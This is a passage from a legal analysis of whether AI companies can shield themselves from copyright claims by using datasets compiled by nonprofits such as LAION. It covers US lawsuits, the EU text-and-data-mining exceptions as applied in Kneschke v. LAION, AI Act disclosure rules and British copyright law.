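Who trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion therefore matters legally. If Stability's own researchers did, Stability made training copies and could face a direct claim for them. If the university group trained them on computers that Stability donated, a plaintiff would need to attribute the group's copying to Stability or show that Stability intended an infringement. After *Cox*, the donation alone would probably not be enough. Stability could not rely on the group's role for later versions that it trained itself.

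The protection also depends on what a model contains. DeviantArt, an art-sharing site, offered an image generator based on Stable Diffusion, which it had not trained. Artists sued it, along with Stability AI and Midjourney, in January 2023. Judge William Orrick dismissed the claims against DeviantArt that October but allowed the artists to amend them. In August 2024 he let the amended copyright claims proceed because the artists had plausibly alleged that the model held their works in compressed form. If they prove this, a company that copies or distributes the finished model could directly infringe copyright even if someone else trained it. Orrick was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he did not rule on whether the allegation is true.

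### The suits closest to the charge

That case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, is also the closest thing to a court test of Baio's account. According to Moreno, the artists allege that LAION had engineers from Stability and Google, and that Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, funded the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. They quote Mostaque calling himself "the biggest backer of LAION" in 2022 and say he backed away from the remark after they sued. Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* records that the original complaint alleged direct and vicarious infringement. Runway later became a defendant. MLex's *Artists add proposed classes to US copyright lawsuit against Runway AI, others* (2026) reported that the artists filed a third amended complaint in February 2026, covering more datasets and products.

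The artists have not sued LAION. A claim against it would face an added difficulty because LAION is based in Germany and American copyright law generally covers only infringement in the United States. Orrick will not rule on the companies' defences soon. In September 2026 he moved the hearing on summary judgment, which would let him decide claims without a trial, to 29 September 2027. He has set no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Copyright claims remain against all four companies.

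The photo agency Getty Images is suing Stability separately in California, partly over generated pictures that contain garbled versions of Getty's trademark. A judge dismissed one of the seven counts in April 2026 and let the others proceed, according to Law360's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd. et al* (2025). A trademark claim about what the generator produces does not depend on who collected the training images.

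YouTube creators sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, in January 2026. They allege that it trained commercial AI features on research datasets, including Microsoft's video dataset HD-VILA-100M. That dataset supplies links and timestamps, so a company using it has to get the videos from YouTube. The creators say Snap circumvented YouTube's technical protections to do this. Fair use would help Snap less against this claim, because circumventing a protection can be unlawful even if the copying that follows is fair. The claim also concerns Snap's own conduct, not that of the researchers who compiled the dataset.

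EleutherAI is one of the few nonprofit dataset makers that rightsholders have sued. In October 2023, a group of authors including the politician Mike Huckabee sued it along with Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg over the use of Books3. They later dropped EleutherAI from the case and continued against companies. Moreno found in January 2024 that many complaints mentioned Common Crawl and LAION without naming them as defendants. So far, rightsholders have mostly pursued the companies that used the datasets, so a nonprofit's involvement has not kept those companies out of court.

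The next major ruling may come in the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies' main defence is that their models learn from works instead of reproducing them. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November. He had not yet ruled later that month.

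## Are nonprofit datasets lawful in the EU and Britain?

European copyright law has no open-ended defence like fair use, so an unlicensed copy has to fit a specific exception. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital works to obtain information such as patterns and correlations. The one for research organisations has a rule about company control, so EU lawmakers had considered something close to data laundering three years before Baio named it.

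### Two exceptions and a rule on company control

Article 3 of the directive, the research exception, lets research organisations and institutions such as libraries copy works to mine them for scientific research if they have lawful access. Rightholders cannot opt out, and contracts cannot forbid the mining. The organisations may keep their copies, stored securely, to check their results later. Article 4, the general exception, lets anyone, including companies, mine lawfully accessible works unless the rightholder has opted out, but they may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Germany put the research exception into section 60d of its Copyright Act and the general exception into section 44b. Rightholders receive no payment under either section.

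Under Article 2(1), a research organisation must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. Its results must also not be "enjoyed on a preferential basis by an undertaking that exercises a decisive influence" over it. Section 60d(2) likewise excludes an organisation if a private company it works with has both a decisive influence on it and preferential access to its results.

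A company's involvement therefore disqualifies a laboratory from the exception only if the same company both controls the laboratory and gets preferential access to its results. A laboratory keeps the exception if the company that controls it gets the results when everyone else does, or if a company pays for early access but has no control. The directive's preamble is somewhat stricter. It excludes organisations that a company controls, for instance as a shareholder or member, if this "could result in preferential access", so the possibility of such access might be enough. Under either reading, an organisation that publishes its dataset to everyone at once has a good argument that it qualifies, even if a company paid for the work.

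Under the research exception in Section 60d, non-commercial researchers may share their copies with a defined group for joint research, or with individuals who check the quality of the work, but not with the public. A nonprofit could not use the exception to publish a folder of pictures, as the University of Washington did with MegaFace, but LAION published only links.

### *Kneschke v. LAION*

Robert Kneschke, the photographer who asked LAION to remove his pictures in 2023, later sued it in Hamburg over one photograph. He had licensed the picture to the stock agency Bigstock, which showed a watermarked preview on its website. From at least January 2021, the site's terms barred visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access it for any purpose, including downloading and scraping. LAION's software downloaded the preview in the second half of 2021, compared the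 image with its description and added the link to LAION-5B. Kneschke asked the court to forbid LAION from copying the photograph for training datasets.

The Hamburg Regional Court (Landgericht, or LG) dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024, in case 310 O 227/23. It held that LAION had copied the photograph without permission but that the research exception allowed this (LG Hamburg, 2024). The judges defined research as a methodical search for new knowledge, which can include collecting data before anyone draws conclusions from it. LAION qualified for the exception because it had made the dataset available to researchers by publishing it free of charge. The judges did not decide whether LAION also did research by developing its own models.

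The judges also relied on free publication in finding that LAION's purpose was non-commercial. They looked only at the activity itself, not at the organisation's structure or funding, and it made no difference that companies might train commercial systems on the dataset. This test is generous, because giving a dataset away is nearly enough to qualify.

Kneschke appealed, and the Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled against him on 10 December 2025, in case 5 U 104/24. The court's press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), explains that LAION could rely on both exceptions. The judges classed building the dataset as applied research because it was methodical, verifiable and aimed at gaining knowledge later. Commercial reuse did not change this because no private company had a decisive influence on LAION. The judges reasoned that an open-source project makes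 its results available to everyone, including companies, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*.

### Could a machine read the ban?

The general exception applied only if Bigstock's ban on bots was not a valid opt-out. German law requires opt-outs for online works to be machine-readable. Both courts thought Kneschke could rely on his agency's ban, but they disagreed about whether a ban written in ordinary English was machine-readable.

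The Regional Court leaned towards treating a prohibition written in ordinary language as machine-readable, without deciding the point. It thought it contradictory to let developers copy works to build models that understand text but not expect them to use such models to read a prohibition. It also suspected that LAION had suitable software in 2021, because its filter had to process the descriptions of pictures. That inference is weak, because a program that can tell whether a caption fits a photograph cannot necessarily interpret a clause in a website's terms.

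The appeal judges held that a machine must be able to interpret the words as a prohibition, not merely load them. The ban appeared in the website's source code as well as its terms, so a program could find it. But Kneschke had not shown that software could understand it in late 2021, and the judges noted that generative systems with that ability came out only at the end of 2022, as CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains. Whoever relies on the exception must prove that there was no opt-out, but the rightholder must set out what the opt-out looked like and, where necessary, why a machine could read it.

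Kneschke also argued that in 2021 someone could easily have programmed a tool to detect such bans, but he raised this too late for the court to consider it, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. The law firm infers that the same sentence might be a valid opt-out today, because the standard depends on the technology available at the time. A company that downloads LAION's pictures now could therefore be bound by a ban that did not bind LAION.

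### Who had to prove company influence

Kneschke argued that LAION was too close to industry to use the research exception. The published judgment omits the companies' names, but the main one resembles Stability AI, because its founder had said in an interview that it financed the dataset. LAION replied that this company had supplied computing resources while the association was starting up, but no money, and that the company was not a member and had no preferential access. If the company was Stability, this denial is hard to reconcile with the LAION-5B paper, which thanks Stability for money.

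The Regional Court placed the burden of proof on Kneschke. He noted that one of LAION's co-founders was the company's head of machine learning operations and that another member worked there as a research scientist. The judges found that these two jobs did not prove that the company had decisive influence over LAION. They added that Kneschke had not alleged that the company received the data on better terms than others.

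Kneschke did have some evidence of preferential access, but it concerned a different company. In a chat on 28 September 2021, a co-founder urged colleagues to finish a dataset quickly because LAION had received $5,000 from someone who, according to Kneschke, worked for a commercial AI provider. The co-founder said they should give this donor the data even if they could not yet release it publicly. LG Hamburg did not decide whether such a promise amounted to preferential access, because nothing suggested that the company controlled LAION.

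Kneschke thus had evidence of influence by one company and early access by another, but the rule requires both for the same company. The appeal judges agreed that he had not proved decisive influence. Bird & Bird report that the judges treated computing power and a $5,000 payment as different from structural control over the research. It also did not matter that members worked for Google or Stability AI, as long as they did not control LAION on their employers' behalf.

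This makes the rule difficult to enforce. Outsiders rarely see a nonprofit's funding agreements or know who chose its projects. LAION held many of its discussions in a public chat, but a photographer suing a more guarded organisation would have even less evidence.

### The Federal Court of Justice

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026, in case I ZR 281/25. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that LAION's download was a copy and said the question was whether an exception justified it. The case concerned only the making of the dataset, whether or not anyone later trained a model on it.

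Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not done any data mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and LAION's software had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining, since it yielded information about whether the picture and text matched, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The German statute favours LAION here, because Section 44b covers the analysis of "one or more" works, in the translation in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). But the directive's definition refers only to analysing "text and data in digital form", and German judges have to interpret their statute in line with the directive.

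Koch said that the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg and decide the case after receiving its answers. A few days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the court as "poised" to refer questions on data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exception. One website gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision (Zeitgeistish, *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026). The Federal Court of Justice had left the date open at the hearing, and the case was still undecided in early December.

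### What a company gains from the nonprofit route

Companies have less reason to let a nonprofit mine the web for them if the general exception allows them to do it themselves. The Court of Justice may soon rule on how far that exception extends in *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher objects to Google's Gemini chatbot using its news articles. Before the judges decide, an Advocate General gives them a non-binding opinion. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing indicated that Google had trained Gemini on this publisher's articles.

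He discussed them anyway, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. He thinks training involves copying protected works, but that the general exception usually permits it. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that developers need lawful access, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. So a company could not have relied on the exception for Books3, even though it got the books from a research collection.

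If the Court agrees, the main advantage of being a nonprofit is freedom from opt-outs. LAION may download and analyse a photograph even if its owner has validly opted out. A company that finds the photograph through LAION's list and downloads it for a commercial model has to rely on the general exception, which doesn't cover works whose owners have opted out. The list may therefore contain works that its commercial users cannot lawfully copy, mostly from large rightsholders such as stock-photo sites.

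As in the United States, a company gains more if it receives only a finished model, which the nonprofit could have trained on opted-out works for its research. The decisive-influence rule would not prevent this if everyone received the model at the same time. The EU's AI Act may narrow the gap by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, but it does not clearly settle how that policy must treat training that someone else has already finished.

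### Did lawmakers mean to include generative AI?

Critics object that the EU did not write these exceptions for systems that produce pictures and text. The German legal scholar Haimo Schack, whose view LG Hamburg discusses, argues that mining extracts information hidden in data, whereas generative AI exploits the creative content of works and ultimately produces competing ones. He thinks lawmakers did not have this problem in mind in 2019. Tim Dornis and Sebastian Stober make a similar argument about training in a study for a German authors' alliance.

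The Regional Court doubted that anyone could separate the information in a digital work from its creative content. It also distinguished between making a dataset, training a model on it and generating pictures with the model. When someone compiles the data, nobody knows how well the training will work or what the model will produce, so the judges would not treat making a dataset as unlawful because of the pictures a model might later generate. Even Dornis and Stober thought the exception probably covers making a dataset.

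The court also relied on the AI Act of 2024, which requires model providers to respect opt-outs under Article 4. Lawmakers would hardly have included that requirement if the article had nothing to do with AI training. This is good evidence of what they assumed in 2024, but weaker evidence of what they assumed in 2019, when the article was adopted. Bird & Bird read the appeal judgment as extending the exception to generative training itself. According to the Federal Court's more cautious summary, the appeal judges found it irrelevant whether later training counts as mining, because comparing a picture with its description already did.

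A Munich court was less accommodating in November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised. The court accepted that the general exception covers copying works to assemble training material, but held that the exception does not cover the copies that training leaves in the model. That case has also gone to appeal. If the distinction survives, a nonprofit's dataset could be lawful even if a model trained on it infringes copyright.

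Kneschke received nothing for the use of his picture. The appeal judges called this "the result of the legislative decision" to exempt such uses from payment, as quoted in heise's *AI Training*. When they weighed his interests, they also counted his ability to opt out against him. That was harsh, since his agency had forbidden bots in writing and he lost partly because machines could not yet interpret the ban.

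### What companies must disclose

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission counts large image and video generators among these models. Under the template it issued in July 2025, providers have to name the large public datasets they used, describe the smaller ones, and list the main websites they scraped themselves. Providers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

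A company that trained on LAION-5B would therefore have to name it, even though a nonprofit compiled it. But the template does not require a list of individual works, so a photographer would still have to search the dataset for their work. A summary could also name WebVid-10M without mentioning Shutterstock, as Meta's paper did. The duty does not require the company to find out who made the works in the datasets it used.

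### Britain's non-commercial exception

Britain did not adopt the 2019 directive, and its law has no counterpart to the general exception. Under section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, added in 2014, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis done for "the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". As under the EU's research exception, a contract cannot take this right away. Unlike the EU exception, the British one depends on the purpose of the research, not on the kind of organisation that does it.

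The British exceptions cited by the Oxford team behind WebVid-10M could cover the team's own downloading and analysis, but they do not extend to a company that receives the data. Under Section 29A, transferring a researcher's copy to someone else or using it for another purpose infringes copyright unless the owner agrees. Of the three legal systems, this rule addresses data laundering most directly. Its effect on WebVid is limited because the team published links and Meta had to obtain the videos itself. Meta needed permission if it made its copies in Britain for a commercial purpose, but American fair use applies if it made them in the United States.

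Where the copying took place also decided much of *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the main British case on image generators. Getty sued in London in 2023, alleging that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion on millions of Getty's pictures. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court therefore never decided whether training on copyrighted pictures infringes British copyright, or whether a nonprofit's part in assembling them matters.

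Getty kept a claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "infringing copy". It argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy because making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it does not store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over generated images that carried its watermarks.

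On this reasoning, a company may bring a model trained elsewhere on unlicensed pictures into Britain, provided that the model does not contain them. It does not matter whether a university or the company trained it. The Munich judges, by contrast, found that OpenAI's models contained memorised lyrics, and in California Judge Orrick has let artists try to prove that models contain their pictures. In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to take the point to the Court of Appeal.
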